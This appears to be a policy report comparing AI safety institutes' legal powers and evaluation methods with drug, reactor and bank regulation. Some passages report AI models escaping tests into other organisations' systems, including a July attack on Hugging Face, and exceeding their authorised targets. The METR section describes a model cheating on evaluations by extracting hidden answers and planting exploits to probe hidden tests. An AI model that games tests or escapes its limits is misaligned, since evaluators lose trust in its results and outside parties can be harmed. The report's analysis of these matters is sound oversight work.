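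The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would mainly require developers to share information rather than give access to their models. They would have to report AI incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

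Its sponsors may no longer agree on it. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

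A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models already in use. The Homeland Security Department would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and it could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a possible gap, because the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

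Obernolte also has a bill to put the centre into law, which would make it harder for a president to abolish. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current amount, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Roll Call's account mentions no power to compel developers, so the centre could become permanent and still depend on their consent.

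If Congress passed all four bills, the strongest powers would go to the NSA, the commerce secretary and the Homeland Security Department. CAISSI could advise the agencies that held the new powers, and its parent department would hold some of them, but it could not promise foreign institutes that the US government would act on a shared finding. The Basel Committee's members, by contrast, are the supervisors who apply its standards in their own countries.

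None of these bills had become law by the end of November. Any that fail to pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both totals are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a mandatory testing law would require either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

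### The EU AI Office

The AI Office's authority comes from the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models that could cause harm on a very large scale, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft or attack.

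The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can first request documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

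The maximum fine for a breach is the larger of two amounts:

maximum fine = the greater of €15 million and 3% × worldwide annual turnover

The two limits on fines, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several times the annual budget of any institute in the Network.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي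 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the recipients included Chinese firms. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

It is not entirely clear whether the AI Office's first requests for information were legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests in general as binding, but says that for some AI systems a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. The AI Office can make a stronger demand by formal decision.

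The Commission faced a harder problem after the July attack on Hugging Face and three cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October, the Commission was demanding detailed information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

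Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that experts therefore doubt it applies to these incidents. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the European market. The dispute matters for pre-deployment evaluation because a developer could argue that the AI Office has no authority over a model until its release. Developers also do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, whereas drug companies need a medicines agency's approval to sell a drug.

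Hardwareluxx found no sanction or finding of a breach in the Commission's first three months as an enforcer. That is a short time, and companies may already be changing their behaviour to avoid a fine. But nobody outside the Commission can yet tell how readily it would withdraw a popular American model, or how the US government would respond.

The AI Office's technical ability is also in doubt. In 2024 CFG argued that the Office might be poorly suited to an institute's scientific work because it was designed mainly to enforce a law. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office had no head of AI safety, while the UK's taskforce had recruited experienced researchers within its first 81 days. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can call on a panel of 60 outside experts. At least in the early years, the only body in the Network with real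 enforcement powers was not one of its best testers.

### The other seven members

South Korea's legal powers over AI developers come closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most computationally demanding systems to assess and reduce their risks. The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches, demand documents, and order a company to stop or correct what it is doing. The fine for ignoring such an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The AI Safety Institute, part of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, does research and testing. A foreign institute that wanted Korea to act on a test result would have to persuade the ministry.

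Japan also has a law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, but it is much weaker. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance, but the Act sets no penalties. Japan's institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, writes testing guides but does not enforce them.

A Canadian government bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have let a minister demand records and order a company to stop using a dangerous system, but it lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which funds and carries out research, had opened two months earlier. It started with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, somewhat less than CAISSI's budget.

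France created INESIA in early 2025 from existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and national metrology laboratory, without setting up a new legal entity. INESIA has less need for powers of its own because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models throughout the EU. Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, which can sign testing agreements with developers but has no power to punish them.

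Australia announced its institute in November 2025, a year after the Network began, to advise the government and existing regulators. Those regulators can enforce consumer or privacy law against an AI company, but enforcing those laws is different from examining a frontier model before its release. Kenya helped found the Network without having an institute.

### Does voluntary access work well enough?

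AI institutes do a good deal of testing under the present arrangement. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

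Developers have reasons to cooperate. They get expert testing, sometimes from staff with access to classified information, and some credit for having allowed it. Some labs told CFG that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Compulsion could damage this relationship. It is harder for a law to make engineers explain a model's quirks or suggest where to look than to make their company hand the model over. CFG also warned that the AI Office's double role might make companies trust it less.

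The European experience so far gives only limited support to that worry. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Commission's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, even though everyone knew fines were coming. Companies may well have cooperated because they expected those fines.

The figure of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret because nobody has published how many important models CAISI did not see, how long it had with each one, or how often a developer changed a model or delayed its release in response to the findings. If developers submit only the models they are comfortable with, CAISI could complete many evaluations and still leave serious gaps.

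Early access is the easiest thing for a developer to withhold. The US order sets no minimum period, and UK AISI has no right to a model at any particular time. It lost all early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, following a White House request to the labs. A statutory right would have given Britain a legal argument, though the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

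It is harder for outsiders to judge how complete an institute's access is. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends standard terms for three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model prompts and read its answers. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box access lies in between. A developer that says it gave the government access could mean any of the three, and under a voluntary agreement it can give as little as it chooses. A law that required access without specifying the level could have the same problem.

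Developers also decide how much to tell governments after an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their testing incidents, but according to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx, the Commission considered their voluntary accounts inadequate. The Commission could then formally demand more information, whereas UK AISI could only have asked again.

Governments, as well as developers, may prefer not to publish findings. The US order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and CAISSI stopped releasing its reports while it still had agreements with the leading companies. The EU has not published the replies it received either. Legal power over developers would not have kept CAISSI publishing. Congress would need to require it to publish, with exceptions for details that could help an attacker.

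Voluntary access is weakest when a tester finds something serious and the developer disagrees. Companies told the House of Commons committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. UK AISI can warn a company and inform ministers, but if the company still thinks the model is safe enough, nobody in Britain has a specific power to stop the release.

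The usual argument for voluntary access is strongest when testers and developers want the same thing, such as finding a security flaw before criminals do. In Verdier's account, regulators' networks also did well when their members' interests aligned. A result that would cost a developer months of sales would put much more strain on voluntary access, and the published record does not show how often such results have occurred.

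Legal powers would not solve this either if institutes lacked the staff to use them. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release a model if the government missed its 30-day deadline for reviewing it, so a shortage of testers could allow models to be released without a completed review.

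## Does an AI model stay the same long enough to be judged jointly?

Even a regulator with ample staff and full legal powers would need to know exactly what it had tested. When two medicines agencies compare findings on a new drug, they have examined the same substance. But two AI institutes could test a model called Claude Mythos Preview a month apart and get different results because the model had changed.

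A single checkpoint stays the same because it is a file of numbers. A developer could store it and let ten institutes test it one after another. But the developer keeps training the model and changing the software around it, so the public may be using a different system by the time the institutes agree on a finding.

### What a fixed product gives a regulator

A drug application specifies the active ingredient, the dose, how the company makes the drug and which patients it is for. The company can't freely change these after approval. Under US rules, it needs the FDA's permission before it sells a drug made with a major manufacturing change, though it can list minor changes in an annual report. A Canadian reviewer who reads the American assessment two years later can therefore assume it still describes the drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*,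 add that a drug already on the market usually can't become riskier because of what its maker does later.

A reactor company submits a documented design. In the United States, nobody can change the most important parts of a certified design without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility building the plant can make many smaller changes without approval, but it has to check them against safety criteria and record them. A foreign regulator can use those records to see how a plant differs from the design the Commission reviewed.

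This stability makes long reviews worthwhile. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide within about 12 months of a standard application, or about eight months for a priority one. British regulators spent five years, from January 2017 to February 2022, assessing the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design.

### What changes in an AI system

The model is the trained network stored in a checkpoint. Customers use a deployed system, which also includes the developer's safeguards, the harness, any tools the model can operate and the amount of computation it may use for each answer. An evaluation can be accurate for the model but misleading about the deployed system. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test. OpenAI ran that test without its product safeguards, so the figure does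 not measure how often customers would see the same behaviour.

The most obvious source of change is new checkpoints, the many versions of a model that developers save during training. Developers often continue training after they have given an institute access. The extra training can teach the model to do something it previously failed at, or make it more willing to help with a dangerous request. It can also make the model safer, in which case an alarming result may be out of date.

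Developers also adjust safeguards without building a new model. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it found that both had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. It then changed which high-risk requests the models would refuse, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An institute that had tested the models' jailbreak resistance before this change would have had to test it again. Safeguards can also differ between customers, so an institute would need to know which customers' version it was testing.

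The harness and tools can change even when the model and safeguards don't. OpenAI updated the harness of its coding product, Codex, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and the makers of the coding agent Devin put the model into their own harness the same day. If an institute finds that a model can describe an attack on a network but can't carry it out because it has no way to run commands, that finding is no longer reassuring once someone connects the model to a terminal.

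Computing effort is easy to overlook because a customer can change it with a setting or a larger budget. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests that limited a model to 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text, per task. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

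Sometimes the risk comes from a combination of models that nobody has tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might seem fairly safe when evaluated separately, but together they could help someone make a weapon.

These changes undermine some findings more than others. A bigger budget or a better harness won't overturn a finding that a checkpoint can carry out a dangerous attack, but any of these changes could overturn a finding that it can't. A government that wants to clear a model for release mostly needs findings that the model can't do something dangerous, and those go out of date fastest.

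### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI has published results for two checkpoints of the same model on a test called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment.

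AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In results published in May, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier capabilities can change with later versions of a model, even without a new release.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the size of the improvement precisely. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six out of ten with a rate of about 26% to 88% (exact 95% confidence intervals), so the two ranges overlap from about 26% to 65%.

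If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, as they did here, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37). AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

The Cooling Tower result is more informative because three completed attacks show that the newer checkpoint can finish it at least some of the time. Anyone who took the April result as evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower would have been wrong about the newer version. The difference between zero and three completions could easily be luck too, if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts (p = 0.21).

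If a second institute had tested only the newer checkpoint and compared its results with AISI's from April, with the model identified only as "Claude Mythos Preview" in both reports, the two teams might have spent weeks looking for a fault in each other's methods. Such confusion is plausible, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. Anthropic gave the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for cyber defence.

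### How quickly the leading model changes

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead in turn, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Half of these 17 leads lasted less than about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days.

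Some of these changes were tiny. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even when it falls within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by only 0.29 points, while the uncertainty range around each score was more than 11 points wide. Epoch thinks several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The turnover has continued since then. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached the top of Epoch's index with a score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

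A separate index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had three leaders within three weeks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Fable 5.2 was still ahead on 17 November, when GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). By then the listed scores for Opus 5.5 and Carbon had each risen by a point, the size of the gap between them, so Carbon's brief lead may not mean much. Fable 5.2's lead over Carbon was several times larger than that gap.

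Older regulators' reviews take much longer than seven weeks, even when several countries work at once. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, agencies in several countries review cancer drugs at the same time but make their own decisions. The median time to approval in its first year was a little over four months, which was exceptionally fast, partly because many applications were for new uses of drugs that regulators already knew.

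| Review | Approximate time | Number of seven-week leads in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cancer drug review under Project Orbis, first-year median | 4 months | 2 to 3 |
| FDA priority review of a new active ingredient, target | 8 months | 5 |
| FDA standard review of a new active ingredient, target | 12 months | 7 |
| British assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor | 5 years | 37 |

The comparison is a little unfair to AI institutes. A model doesn't change when a rival overtakes it, and people may keep using it long afterwards. The FDA doesn't restart a review because another company has launched a better drug. But AI institutes exist largely to find out what the most capable models can do. If ten of them took a year to agree on a joint finding about the leading model, they would probably miss several of its successors.

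The 30 days of access in the US voluntary framework would fit within a typical lead, but would be too short for institutes to test the model one after another. They would have to test it together or divide the work.

### Reactors and medical software change too

Nuclear regulators have reviewed designs jointly while they were still changing. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement on the EPR, a French-designed reactor that all three were assessing. They objected that its safety systems were too closely connected to its ordinary controls and asked for changes. The designers revised the system, and each regulator judged the solution for its own country's plants.

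A nuclear approval can also arrive after the company's plans have changed. The US regulator certified NuScale's 50-megawatt small reactor in January 2023, six years after the company applied. By then NuScale wanted to build a 77-megawatt version, which needed separate approval and got it in May 2025.

Stability is a matter of degree. When reactor engineers change a pump or a control circuit, they can usually work out which safety calculations depend on it and redo those. But nobody can reliably tell from the changes that further training makes to a model's weights which test results still hold, so the institutes have to run the tests again.

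The FDA's approach to medical software comes closer to solving this problem. Some medical devices use machine learning, and their makers want to retrain them as they collect more data. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

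For example, a company might want its stroke-detection software to work with scans from another make of machine. Its plan could specify the new training data, the test images and the minimum accuracy that the retrained software must reach. If the software falls short, the company can't release the update under the plan.

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published shared principles for these plans, including that a plan should be focused and based on evidence. They could agree on how a company should handle changes without agreeing to approve the same products.

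AI institutes could borrow part of this idea. They might agree that a developer could tighten its safeguards without a full retest, while a new checkpoint would trigger a shorter set of cyber and biology tests. But the stroke software has one purpose and a measurable standard of success. A frontier developer trains a model to improve at many things at once and often learns what it can do only afterwards, so it can't list every change in advance. A plan for a frontier model would mainly have to specify which events require new tests, and this will cause disputes. The proposed American AI Security Act, for example, would require another review of a "substantially modified" model, so somebody would have to decide how much modification is substantial.

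### Approving a product or supervising a company

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation, applied in a simple way, would suit frontier AI poorly. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out required experiments on a product and then obtain a government licence that depends at least partly on the results.

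One of Carpenter and Ezell's reasons against approval regulation is that the regulated product is hard to define. Their other reasons would apply even if models never changed. Regulators are deeply uncertain about what harms to expect, so they may not know what to test for. The risks may spread beyond the people who use the product. Responsibility is also divided, because one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may build it into a service. Carpenter and Ezell think governments might overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, so they do not rule out approval regulation in the future.

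Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem of definition with California's SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many frontier models. It almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, because its strength came partly from spending more time on each answer.

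They conclude that a law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. In their example, the law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The list of such companies changes much more slowly than the list of leading models. A regulator could also examine risks that evaluating a model would not reveal, such as poor protection against theft or a failure to vet staff.

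Bank supervisors already work in roughly this way. Because a bank makes new loans every day, they apply the Basel capital formula to whatever it holds on the reporting date and examine how it manages its risks, rather than approving a particular version of it. Some American examiners work full-time at the largest banks. For international banks, supervisors from several countries share their findings in groups called supervisory colleges. Supervisors don't assume that last year's examination still describes the bank, but they can learn whether its managers notice and fix problems.

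This is a good answer to the objection that models change too quickly for joint oversight. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already proposed that oversight of AI continue after release, including by responding to new information about a model's capabilities and uses.

Supervising companies leaves gaps, though. A company that spends less than $1 billion could still build a dangerous model, particularly as methods improve. Developers also sometimes publish a model's weights. Every institute can then download the same file, which makes joint testing easy, but other people can train the model further, and the original developer can't control what they do. Institutes would still need to test important modified versions of these models.

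Supervisors also need continuing access to the company. The Basel Committee's members can demand a bank's records at any time, while an institute with a voluntary testing agreement may see one checkpoint of a model for a few weeks. The institute might never learn that the developer has changed the safeguards or trained a stronger version.

Because AI models change, institutes cannot cooperate by having one approve a named model and the others accept that approval for as long as the name stays in use. They could still rely on each other's findings for a limited time if each report identified the exact checkpoint, safeguards, harness, tools and computing budget. The developer would have to tell them when any of these changed, and someone would have to check that the developer had done so.

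## How reliable are AI evaluations beside the tests older regulators use?

Even if two AI institutes received the same checkpoint of a model, with the same safeguards, tools and computing budget, they would still need to agree on how to test it and what the results meant. Medicines agencies dealt with this problem for generic drugs decades ago, and two agencies that review the same study will nearly always reach the same verdict.

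### How regulators compare a generic drug with the original

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as an existing brand-name drug. Its maker has to show bioequivalence instead of repeating the original clinical trials. Bioequivalence means the body absorbs about the same amount of the ingredient from both products, at about the same speed.

In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the generic on one occasion and the original on another, in random order. Staff take blood samples for hours or days after each dose, and the company uses them to calculate each volunteer's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration in the blood. The company then estimates the ratio of the generic to the original for each measurement, with a 90% confidence interval to allow for chance variation. The generic passes only if both intervals lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

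The ends of the interval come from the ratio and a factor, k:

lower end = ratio ÷ k

upper end = ratio × k

k = e^(t × s × √(2/n))

Here n is the number of volunteers, s measures how much one person's absorption varies from dose to dose, and t is a standard statistical multiplier. With 24 volunteers and variation of about 20%, s is 0.198, t is 1.717 and k is about 1.103.

If a generic's average total exposure is 95% of the original's, its interval runs from 86.1% to 104.8%, so it passes on exposure. A second generic, tested in the same way, has a ratio of 87% and an interval from 78.9% to 96.0%. It fails, even though 87% is within the limits, because the data don't rule out a true ratio below 80%. If the company ran a larger study with 48 volunteers and found the same ratio and variation, k would fall to about 1.070 and the interval would run from 81.3% to 93.1%, which passes.

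An American reviewer and a French one would both reject the 24-volunteer study of the second drug. Before the company recruited anyone, their agencies had settled on the same quantity to measure, procedure, way of stating uncertainty and pass mark. This leaves the reviewers very little to judge, so neither needs to trust the other's judgement.

The limits are a convention. Regulators decided that for most drugs a difference of up to about 20% in exposure doesn't matter to patients, but no biological threshold separates 79% from 81%. Agencies still set different limits for drugs where a small change in dose can harm a patient. European regulators narrow the limits to roughly 90–111%, while the FDA adjusts them to how variable the drug is. ICH, the drug regulators' network, adopted a common guideline on bioequivalence studies for ordinary tablets and capsules only in 2024, 34 years after ICH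 began.

Generic drugs are about the easiest case in medicine. Decisions on new drugs take much more judgement, but agencies usually agree on those too. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*, Kashoki and colleagues (2020) found that the European and American agencies reached the same decision on 91% of 107 applications at first and 98% in the end.

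### What do AI evaluations measure?

Any competent laboratory can measure the concentration of a known substance in blood. AI institutes want to know something less definite, such as whether a model would help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. They can't safely test this directly, so they measure performance on tasks they hope are related to it. A high score on DualChem's 600 questions shows that a model knows chemistry that someone could misuse, but not whether a beginner could follow the model's answers in a laboratory.

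The companies and the institutes both acknowledge the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the measurement science of AI safety "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* summarises a paper on gaps in current safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. Many tests count how often a model refuses a harmful request made in a single message. But a model might refuse at first and then give the same information after a user slowly changes the context over a long conversation. The refusal rate, though accurate, would then be a poor measure of how the model behaves with a persistent user.

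Academic benchmarks have the same weakness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it.

Even a test with a clear purpose can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects for a model to fix, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for quality, and it became the standard measure of coding ability.

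In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in the benchmark that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, and the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, which may also have faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests can lower a model's score by rejecting a correct fix, while exposure during training can raise it because the model may remember the original fix. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and Epoch AI has since rated it "Flawed".

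A heavily used benchmark that people had screened failed an audit by its own publisher after about 18 months. A drug laboratory can check its equipment much sooner by running a sample of known concentration. AI institutes have no comparable check because no model's true cyber ability is known in advance.

Evaluators can at least keep test questions secret. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes like those in SWE-bench.

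### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It summarises each model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure is more clearly defined than most AI measurements, and METR reports the uncertainty in its estimates.

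When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

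METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

All three estimates use the same model and the same attempts, but they treat cheating differently. Counting it as failure probably understates what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust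 measurement.

The choice also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

Even under METR's usual rule, the top of Sol's interval is eight times the bottom, compared with about 1.2 times in the 24-volunteer drug studies. METR's interval uses a stricter confidence level, but that explains only a small part of the difference. If the bioequivalence rule applied here, the whole interval would have to fall on one side of a limit, so Sol could not be shown to be above or below any limit between 5 and 40 hours.

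METR judged that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models at software and research, and so couldn't fully automate AI research. But it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't lead it to change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

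An agreed rule for counting cheating would remove some of the disagreement between evaluators, but how often a model cheats also seems to depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. Two institutes with the same scoring rule could still get different results because one wrote its instructions more carefully. More than one tester has found cheating, and in more than one model. In July 2026 AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

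### Two harnesses and two very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra two sets of scores, one for each of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

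ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and it cost slightly less to run.

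When OpenAI launched Astra, it cited the 99.9% figure and said the model had saturated the benchmark. Many news reports then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this mistake. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the harness's effect weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described Sol's results with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

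Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's own features. An institute that wants to know how much harm a model could do should probably look at the higher score, since a determined attacker would use whatever features were available. But comparing that score with another institute's result from a neutral harness would repeat the journalists' mistake.

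Choosing one official harness wouldn't settle this. A neutral harness could miss dangerous abilities, and using each developer's own would make models hard to compare. Every drug agency can learn what it needs from the same study of a generic drug. AI institutes would need to agree on what they want to find out before they could agree on a test procedure.

### Is there a result that requires action?

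To judge whether Sol was dangerous, METR compared it with the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. Most thresholds for frontier AI likewise come from companies' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies, and reports that the ones METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the potential to help someone develop a biological weapon. The companies write these thresholds, decide whether a model has crossed them, and can change them.

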